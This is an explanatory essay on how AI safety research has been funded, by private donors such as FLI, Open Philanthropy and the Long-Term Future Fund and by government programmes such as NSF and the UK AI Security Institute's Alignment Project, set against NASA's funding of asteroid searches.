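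FLI had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and because it wanted a say in the process. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round of review. Ten advanced, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy believes none of the ten would have advanced without him, so one reviewer may have decided more than a tenth of the final list.

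Musk gave his money on the condition that FLI spend $2 million a year for three years. Every one-year project used part of the first year's $2 million but none of the money for the second and third years, so FLI could not have spent the whole sum if it had funded many short projects. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for some of the short projects, and its staff helped applicants spread other budgets over three years.

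Universities had to accept low overheads. The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* allowed at most 15%. Oxford's cheapest postdoc costs £50,501 a year to employ, so 15% would be £7,575. The lower British overhead figure used earlier is £64,831, so a university charging typical rates would have to find about £57,000 a year for each postdoc. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their employers.

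FLI first expected most projects to cost between $100,000 and $500,000, Communications of the ACM reported, but it later told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who had considered withdrawing because a long proposal no longer seemed worth the trouble. Some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw, but Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why. It thought this might help explain why the winning projects included so little on deep learning, the method behind today's most capable AI systems.

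FLI was run entirely by volunteers at the time, which kept its costs down but left little time for planning. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's estimate. It also saw a conflict of interest, because FLI was asking it for money while advising it on how much the proposals deserved.

### What the grants paid for

The winners received very different sums. The table combines figures from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* and Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015).

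| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Control of autonomous machines |
| Heather Roff | $136,000 | Human control of AI weapons |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | Training AI researchers in reasoning skills |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050 | A summer programme on rationality |
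| Moshe Vardi, Rice | $69,000 | AI and the future of work |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | A part-time researcher for a year |

Bostrom's centre and the four grants for conferences and education (to Wallach, Salamon, Steinhardt and Vardi) received $1.95 million. That left about $5 million for the other 32 projects, or some $160,000 each. Many of these lasted three years, and Open Philanthropy was surprised that they averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor could use such a grant to pay part of a student's costs, but not to hire a postdoc.

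Small grants also make it easy to relabel existing work. A professor who already studies software verification, for example, can describe the next paper as AI safety and accept $60,000 a year for writing it. Open Philanthropy became more worried about this after watching the projects for 18 months. The risk is greater when the grant is too small to hire someone new, because the work then falls to people already busy with something else.

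Open Philanthropy assessed the first 18 months in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then the recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It might have funded nine others itself, and doubted they would have happened without the competition. But it suspected some or all of another 14 would have gone ahead anyway. Six of these were on policy and strategy, and the grants for the other eight went to people or organisations within effective altruism.

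A funder that had helped pay for the projects made these judgements quickly and admitted to low confidence in them. Still, its doubts are credible because it had no obvious reason to invent them. If they are right, up to 14 of the 37 grants may have paid for research that would have happened anyway. The grants' effect on reputations may have mattered more. The winners included the president of the main American association for AI research, which must have made the subject look less eccentric to researchers who did not win.

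### When the grants ended

One-year grants ended in August 2016 and longer ones in August 2018. The longer ones consisted of separate one-year grants because of how FLI received its own money. Recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan and to get a university's approval for hiring. A postdoc is unlikely to move to another country for a three-year job if only the first year is certain.

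In July 2018 FLI awarded a second round of grants from the same $10 million. This round concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks (Future of Life Institute, 2018). An economist or weapons-law specialist who had won a grant in 2015 therefore had less chance of a second one.

Several winners stayed in the field. Stuart Russell founded CHAI a year after the competition. Owain Evans continued his research at FHI, where Owen Cotton-Barratt, another winner, later ran the Research Scholars Programme. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A few such careers would be easy to find even if the grants had not helped most winners.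 Russell and Christiano were already committed to the subject, so the money probably sped up their work more than it drew them into the field.

### Fellowships for doctoral students

In 2018, Open Philanthropy began a yearly fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The 2019 class had eight members. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) puts their support at about $2,325,000 over five years, or about $58,000 a year for each fellow. The total was an estimate, partly because the funder could not know future tuition fees.

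A fellowship cost about as much per year as many 2015 projects, but it paid for much more research time. Each fellowship supported one person for most or all of a doctorate, whereas a project grant of the same size might be divided among a professor, a student and some travel. The $7.2 million available in the 2015 competition would have paid for 24 fellows for five years at the 2019 rate. Spending it that way would not have involved several dozen established academics, though, and fellows need established academics to supervise them.

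A fellowship also gives the student more freedom. A student paid from a supervisor's grant normally has to work on that grant's subject, while one with outside money can choose a supervisor and may even change topic halfway through. The donor accepts the risk that the new topic will have nothing to do with safety.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started its second funding programme in 2021, worth $25 million, with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI staff explained on the charity's podcast that the programme included fellowships for individuals as well as research grants. FLI's first programme, six years earlier, had mainly funded projects.

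### Small grants and new laboratories

Some people need money before they are ready for a five-year fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, makes grants to individuals as well as organisations. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) includes an award of up to $40,000 to support a doctoral student's career in technical AI safety. Its *May 2021* (2021) includes $6,917 for a research assistant to two people at CSER.

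Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, which was three times the success rate in FLI's competition. Of the applications it did not reject immediately, it accepted half. The median response time was 29 days. A grant of this size could let someone test an idea for several months or finish a paper between two jobs, but it would not give them an employer, a pension or a reason to expect that they would still be working on the subject two years later.

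New professors are also good candidates for grants because, as with Russell at CHAI, the university already pays their salaries. In May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund said it supported a new academic laboratory for AI safety because it expected the laboratory to attract promising junior researchers and change the thinking of more senior ones. One grant could do both if the professor stayed in post and kept working on safety after the grant ended.

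By the mid-2020s, AI safety had plenty of students. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme that finds mentors for early-career researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

Keeping researchers at universities is more difficult. The average American doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company if they want to work on the most advanced models. Doctoral fellowships can't fix this, because they end when recipients become employable. Most of the former CHAI students whose jobs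 are known left universities.

### Permanent posts

Most professors who work on AI safety hold posts in computer science and chose to work on safety themselves. This has worked well for them because their jobs do not depend on a donor. But if a department's only safety researcher leaves for another university, the department has no obligation to hire another.

CSER's 2026 assistant professorship is the clearest recent case of a faculty post defined by existential risk. Cambridge initially had funding for only three years. As with the fixed-term posts at CHIA, the university created a conventional academic title before it had permanent funding.

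A department may refuse a donor's offer to pay for a long-term post. Suppose a computer science department has too few people to teach databases and a donor offers it a chair in AI safety. The chair would not solve the teaching problem, and the department might have to give the new professor an office and students that it had intended for someone else. It would also have few candidates to choose from. If the best of them was weaker than a candidate in another subject, the department would have to appoint the weaker candidate or leave the money unused.

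A university that accepts an endowed chair with a narrow title could still be filling it in fifty years, when the subject may be out of fashion. A donor who agrees to a broader title, such as the ethics of technology, reduces that risk for the university, but the second or third holder might have no interest in human extinction.

Then there is the question of who pays when a temporary gift ends. At Oxford's 2025–26 rates, a permanent lecturer costs £74,994 to £100,189 a year before overheads. If a donor paid for the first five years of a thirty-year career, the gift would be £375,000 to £501,000. The university would have to find the other 25 years' salary, or

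25 × £74,994 = £1.87 million

at the lower rate and £2.5 million at the higher, without allowing for rises in pay. With a 4% draw, an endowment of the same size would have paid for the post indefinitely. The university can spread its cost over 25 years, so it does not need all that money at once, but the donor has still left it with by far the larger bill.

A department that expects a professor to retire in five years could make this acceptable by hiring the donor-funded lecturer now and using the professor's salary to fund the post after the retirement. It could also rely on student fees, as CSER hopes to do. Both options work only if the department wants the post for its own reasons, which a large gift can encourage but not guarantee.

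### A few large donors

Individual researchers have few places to apply. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp calculate that by 1 December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. They note that not all of the AI money concerned existential risk.

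Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". This category may not exactly match the one used for its earlier spending, but Coefficient seems to have spent more on AI in a couple of years than in all the years up to the end of 2021.

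These figures are amounts, and calculating their share of the whole field's funding would depend on whether one counted the safety teams inside AI companies. Shares are easier to calculate for particular projects. Musk supplied about 83% of the money for the 2015 competition, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the CHAI funding tallied on the EA Forum. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can try other funders, but Transformer describes the donors who support many of the training programmes as a "tight circle" close to effective altruism. The donors' staff often know each other, and people move between the donors and the organisations they fund.

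Some of this funding is hard for outsiders to trace. Fifty-two of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees from 2022 and early 2023 asked it not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. They may simply have wanted privacy, but readers of their later papers might not know who had supported them.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, the field seemed about to gain another very large donor in the Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund supported research, media, individuals and new organisations. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, these grants strengthened effective altruism and longtermism and increased their influence on how people elsewhere thought about AI. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund dissolved.

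An endowed foundation can keep paying after its founder's business fails, because its capital is separate from the business, but the Future Fund depended on a fortune that disappeared within days. Recipients who were waiting for a payment could no longer expect it. Those who had been paid worried about having to return the money, since creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover gifts it made before it failed.

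Individual researchers were more exposed than institutions to the loss of a donor. A centre with four funders can usually pay a salary from another budget for a few months. Someone who has left a job to live on a single grant cannot do this, and the people best placed to help may have lost money from the same donor.

Ahmed and co-authors found the community "still going strong" after the collapse. This was partly because other funders survived, but researchers depended on them even more with the Future Fund gone. As a small example, Open Philanthropy ran a prize competition on AI in 2023 that *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes as the spiritual successor to one the Future Fund had started.

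### Whether researchers fear their funders

Cremer was at FHI and Kemp at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, so both worked for institutes that relied on the donors they discussed. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. They say a sustainable and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. They doubt most people would agree, and think the approach appeals to important funders, including a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

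In a post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer says that she and Kemp wrote 28 versions of the paper before publishing it and showed it to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement. Some senior scholars warned them privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from effective altruist donors. Some also tried to stop publication, largely, Cremer says, for fear of offending those donors. Others thanked the two for writing the paper but did not want to be named as agreeing with it. Cremer adds that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified.

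Several grantmakers replied under the post. One wrote that such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any funding decision he made. Another said that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of Effective Altruism Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas, and a fourth person offered to find money for anyone who wanted to write them.

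The promises were public and specific, and Cremer does not name any grant that a funder refused or withdrew because of the paper. The paper later appeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a 2024 book. But promises to two researchers whose paper is widely discussed do little for an unknown postdoc. The Long-Term Future Fund rejects most applicants, and a rejected critic cannot easily tell whether the criticism was a factor. Researchers can therefore still fear that criticism will lose them funding, even if every funder behaves well. The best evidence of that fear's effects would be the papers people decided not to write, but nobody can count those.

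One commenter thought the paper had met resistance because it was poorly argued and tried to cover too much, and said a funder may reasonably stop supporting someone who keeps making bad arguments, whichever side they are on. The commenter admitted that this is difficult, because funders have to tell good criticism from bad when their own views are under attack. Others compared Open Philanthropy with a Christian or animal rights charity, which nobody expects to fund its opponents. That comparison works for the choice of subject, since a donor worried about AI can decline to pay for research on malaria. But a donor that pays someone to estimate the danger from AI should not mind when the estimate is low.

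Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy is willing to fund challenges to its views. It paid philosophers at GPI who published objections to longtermism. In 2023 it held a competition for arguments that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was, and it awarded a total of $225,000 to six of the 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk. Transformer published its criticism of the field's insularity while Coefficient was its main funder.

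The competition shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for disagreement about forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the funder would pay for criticism of its own power, because none of the questions covered that topic and Open Philanthropy chose the winners itself.

Ahmed and co-authors argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, choose a career after following debates on online forums, and end up at an AI company, reading safety papers from the same forums in their spare time. Prize competitions are one of the four practices they examine, so a contest that a funder sees as an invitation to critics might also bring more people into the community. *AI extreme risk philanthropic sector*, an overview of these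 donors and the organisations around them, instead describes a "loose set of communities". If the community is as coherent as Ahmed and co-authors think, donors could end up surrounded by people who agree with them, even if nobody was ever punished for disagreeing or afraid to do so.

Fashions in research show how this might happen. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided" and attributes it partly to grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more humorous explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Neither remark proves that the money went to the wrong subject. Public funders shape research too, as FHI found when the European Union paid it to study human enhancement. But a researcher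 on extinction who dislikes one funder's priorities may have only two or three serious alternatives, whereas a physicist can often try another agency.

Cremer wants to break up the largest funders, protect whistleblowers and let more people take part in decisions about grants. Breaking up Coefficient would give rejected applicants another funder to apply to, which is valuable even if the new funders held similar opinions. It would do less to widen the range of opinions among funders unless some of the new money came from donors who had never belonged to effective altruism. Researchers would also have more applications to write, and someone living on a $37,000 grant already has to start the next application within months.

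## Government money for asteroid search and AI safety

Researchers who would rather not depend on a few private donors can apply for government funding. In the 1990s, the US Congress acted on experts' warnings about asteroids by giving NASA a numerical target for its asteroid search and a deadline for meeting it. Several governments have more recently begun to fund research on AI safety. Nobody has found an equivalent target for that work, and the main public programmes fund projects lasting from a few months to four years.

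### Asteroids: from a workshop to a target

At the start of the 1990s Congress asked NASA for two studies, one on how to find threatening asteroids faster and one on how to deflect or destroy them. The first led to an international workshop and then, in 1992, to a NASA report named after a project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, *The Spaceguard Survey*. *The Spaceguard Survey* argued that a very unlikely disaster can still be worth preparing for, as Rees later argued about other dangers.

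The scientists at the workshop could also say how to prepare. According to *The Spaceguard Survey*, which summarizes their conclusions, asteroids and short-period comets make up about 90% of the objects that might hit Earth, and those over one kilometre wide pose the greatest risk. Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can tell whether it may hit Earth in the next several centuries. This usually leaves decades to act, but comets on very long orbits give much less warning.

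*An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes the plan, which required six telescopes with mirrors two to three metres across. At the 1992 rate of discovery, a nearly complete census of the large asteroids would have taken several centuries. NASA expected the new network to cut this to about 25 years by raising discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand a month.

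Congress did not immediately order a search. David Morrison, a NASA scientist, had presented the plan to a House committee in 1993. When he returned nine years later, he recalled that there had been "very little recognition or support" outside that committee (Morrison 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter, leaving dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. A NASA working group then prepared another plan, with a suggested five-year budget.

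In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre wide within ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The impacts on Jupiter probably made the danger easier to believe in, but they did not produce quick action. The directive came four years after them and six years after the Spaceguard report.

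### What the search cost

NASA took 12 years instead of the targeted 10 to locate at least nine tenths of the asteroids most capable of ending civilisation, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. NASA spent $3 million to $5 million a year on the search and related work, or $36 million to $60 million over the 12 years. The lower total is about what Open Philanthropy gave CHAI and GPI combined.

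In 2005, before NASA had met its earlier target, Congress set it the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. Smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous, but funding for the search hardly changed. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* says that over the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters employees spent on travel.

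| Year | NASA's spending on asteroid search and defence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $3 million to $5 million | 90% of objects over 1 km by 2008 |
| 2009 | About $3.75 million | 90% of objects over 140 m by 2020 |
| 2019 | $150 million | The same, by then out of reach |

The 2019 figure includes space missions, which NASA had begun to fund, as well as searching. It is still only 15% of the billion dollars a year that Rees thought worth spending.

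New scientific arguments had little to do with most of the growth in funding for asteroid searches. In 2010 the White House proposed a fivefold increase. According to SpacePolicyOnline, the Obama administration wanted to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon and send astronauts to study it, so it had a separate reason to look for asteroids. Interest in the danger rose sharply after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. NASA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later recalled that in 2014 it had found one full-time employee running the entire search programme, managing the research and budget and dealing with other agencies and countries. NASA opened an office for planetary defence in 2016.

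NASA missed the 2020 deadline and is still working towards the 140-metre target. It is relying heavily on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, according to the Space.com columnist Leonard David. In *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a 2024 budget appeal, the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development called the telescope the only practical way to reach the target in as little as ten years. The project needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA's leaders, short of money for other planetary missions, asked Congress for only $40 million. Congress gave the project $90 million.

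### Why Congress could agree

The asteroid proposal had goals fixed in advance and a fair chance of producing results, which Currie says reviewers require of research. Astronomers can also estimate how much of the search remains. If 90 of the next 100 large asteroids that a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 90% of all large asteroids. The true share may be a little lower, because the missing ones tend to be harder to see, but a member of Congress can understand the figure and ask about it every year.

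The search was also limited to ten years, so Congress could approve it without committing to a permanent field of research. This made the first request easier, but a programme that reaches its target loses its main reason for funding. The 2005 law solved this by setting a new target.

NASA already employed specialists and knew how to pay for observing time on telescopes around the world, so nobody had to found an institute to search for asteroids. Astronomers who found a new object were doing ordinary astronomy, so they did not have to persuade a philosophy faculty to hire them or worry about a reputation for studying the end of the world.

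All this made it easy to fund a small search but not a large one, as the years at $4 million and the dispute over NEO Surveyor show. With a measurable target, Congress could see how far NASA was falling behind, but it could still decline to pay for a faster search.

### The US National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a programme on AI safety in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the total. NSF ran the competition, and employees of the two donors could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

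American universities and research non-profits could ask for up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. It announced $10.9 million for the first round, which went to 11 projects according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting. The average award was about $990,000. Over three or four years, that is roughly $250,000 to $330,000 a year, at least four times the yearly average in FLI's 2015 competition. Unlike FLI, NSF set no special limit on overheads, so universities would have less of those costs to cover themselves.

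NSF also made it harder for academics to relabel existing work as safety research, which Open Philanthropy feared some had done with FLI's small grants. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, explain why it mattered and test whether their methods achieved it. NSF excluded research that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate at its usual tasks, as well as research on protecting systems from attackers.

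NSF held two rounds of the call, with a final deadline in January 2024, and has since archived it. It still funds related work under other names. NSF and another federal agency gave $20 million to an institute for "trustworthy AI" led by the University of Maryland. In August, the institute divided just over $515,000 among five projects (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). The topics include safer drones and how people express trust in AI, which are useful but only distantly related to human extinction.

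### The UK AI Security Institute and its partners

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests powerful AI models and gives grants to outside researchers. Its first grant scheme funded 20 projects on the effects of AI on systems such as hospitals and financial markets. Each project received a seed grant of up to £200,000, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. In March 2025 AISI opened a Challenge Fund for research on topics including cyberattacks and misuse.

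The much larger Alignment Project followed in July 2025, starting with £15 million from AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and various companies, charities and public bodies. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the project's advisers included two winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

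By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That is at most one in 13, a lower success rate than in FLI's competition. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000.

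Canada's AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, both back the Alignment Project, but their contributions are harder to measure because the British announcements do not list them. One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who also sits on the project's advisory board. According to AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessments. Its announcement does not mention whether Bengio had any role in them.

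| Programme | Total | Each project | Recommended or maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million | Three or four years |
| AISI, systemic safety | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Not given in the announcement |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Not given on AISI's grants page | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not given on AISI's grants page |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly, otherwise 6 to 24 |

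The Alignment Project promises to cover all eligible costs. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists salaries, minor equipment, software, travel and overheads as eligible costs. A university can claim 20% of its labour costs as overheads without further paperwork, or calculate a higher figure and have AISI check it. The money cannot pay for training, long-lived equipment, seeking more funding or setting up a new organisation, so a grant like this could not have started CSER.

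None of these programmes has a target comparable to the 90% target for asteroids. NSF said it would count its programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. That standard is sensible, but it includes no number or date. AISI ties its payments to milestones, which show whether a team has done the work it promised. They don't measure what fraction of the danger the work has removed, so a minister can't use them to determine how much more money the problem needs.

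### Projects, not posts

Public grants can pay for research staff, but only while a project lasts. If a British university spent an entire average award of £450,000 on postdocs, it could fund six or seven years of their time, with overheads at 20% of labour costs and Oxford's 2025–26 rates. With the typical British overheads used earlier, it could fund three or four years. That would be useful for a research group, but each postdoc's contract would last two years at most if the project kept to the recommended length.

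Projects that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds directly are much shorter, and few people will move to another city for a job that lasts six months. In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an applicant pointed out that starting within about two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables and that it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. It also allowed later starts for new professors who were still hiring.

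The grants do not suit doctoral students well either. They can pay a student who works on the project but are not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. After a two-year project, the student would need about £51,600 for the remaining two years at the 2025–26 rate. NSF's longer awards suit students better, since four years covers most of an American doctorate.

Payment can also be a difficulty. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI pays monthly in arrears, although it may make one advance payment in exceptional cases. A small non-profit, unlike a large university, may not be able to pay salaries while it waits, and an independent researcher normally needs a host organisation to handle the money.

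These terms favour established academics with permanent posts and existing teams, who can begin quickly and do not need the grant to live on. The Alignment Project has attracted some eminent ones, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who won a grant with colleagues to study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. They can do this work from chairs in economics, whereas GPI's economists had to join a philosophy faculty. Any doctoral students they assign to it will graduate as economists whom other departments can hire.

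This funding brings expert attention and some research capacity without a new institute. But younger researchers still have to look for another job when the project ends, as they did under most of the private grants. Neither NSF nor AISI requires universities to create a permanent post in return for a grant, and AISI's rules would make it very hard to use the money for one.

### Safety, security or existential risk

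Governments seldom say they are funding research on existential risk. NSF's call is about "safe learning-enabled systems" and gives healthcare, criminal justice and finance as examples. The Alignment Project's guidance refers to safety and security risks from misaligned systems. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan presents alignment as a way to earn public trust so that more people will use AI. The release also mentions faster medical scans and new jobs.

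The research can be much closer to existential risk than this language suggests. One of the Alignment Project's two main questions is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to. This is the control problem that worries Russell. Open Philanthropy filed its grant to NSF under potential risks from advanced AI, while NSF described the same programme in quite different terms.

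Because the wording is cautious, a minister can defend spending on safe medical software to voters who find talk of extinction absurd, and a young researcher can put "AI safety" on a CV with little fear of the reputation trap. But reviewers can also fill the programme with projects on present-day problems without breaking any rule. As with CFI, nobody can say what share of the £27 million pays for work on existential risk.

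### When governments change their minds

The main objection to relying on public money is that a government can change what it funds or stop funding altogether. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). It continued to work on alignment under the new name, and the Alignment Project began five months later. But a body with "security" in its name can more easily prioritize cyberattacks over less immediate dangers.

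Academics who planned to apply to the Alignment Project's second round have a better reason to complain, since any work they did on proposals may have been wasted. In February 2026 the government said that the round would open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

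Asteroid research faced a more direct threat in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting NASA's total budget by 24% and its science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47%, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. This was the largest one-year cut NASA had ever faced, according to Dreier's *White House NASA Budget Submissions, % change vs. prior-year appropriations*.

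The proposal would have ended a mission that NASA was considering reusing to study Apophis, an asteroid larger than the Empire State Building. Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), so studying it during that pass cannot wait for a larger budget.

Congress rejected most of the overall cut. NASA's 2026 budget was $24.4 billion, nearly 30% more than the White House had requested, according to the reference page *Budget of NASA*. Supporters of planetary defence in Congress could also point to a target that earlier members had written into law. The Alignment Project has no such target, and its funders could drop the second round without changing any law.

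Private donors are no more reliable than governments, as the collapse of FTX showed, and a legislature cannot restore the grants they stop paying. Someone on a short contract, though, is in much the same position whether a philanthropist or a minister has lost interest in the work.

A government can also end a grant programme and keep spending on the subject. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement followed security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, much as interest in asteroids rose after Chelyabinsk. The extra money for AISI is more than four times the Alignment Project's total budget, but the article does not specify how much of it,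 if any, will go to universities.
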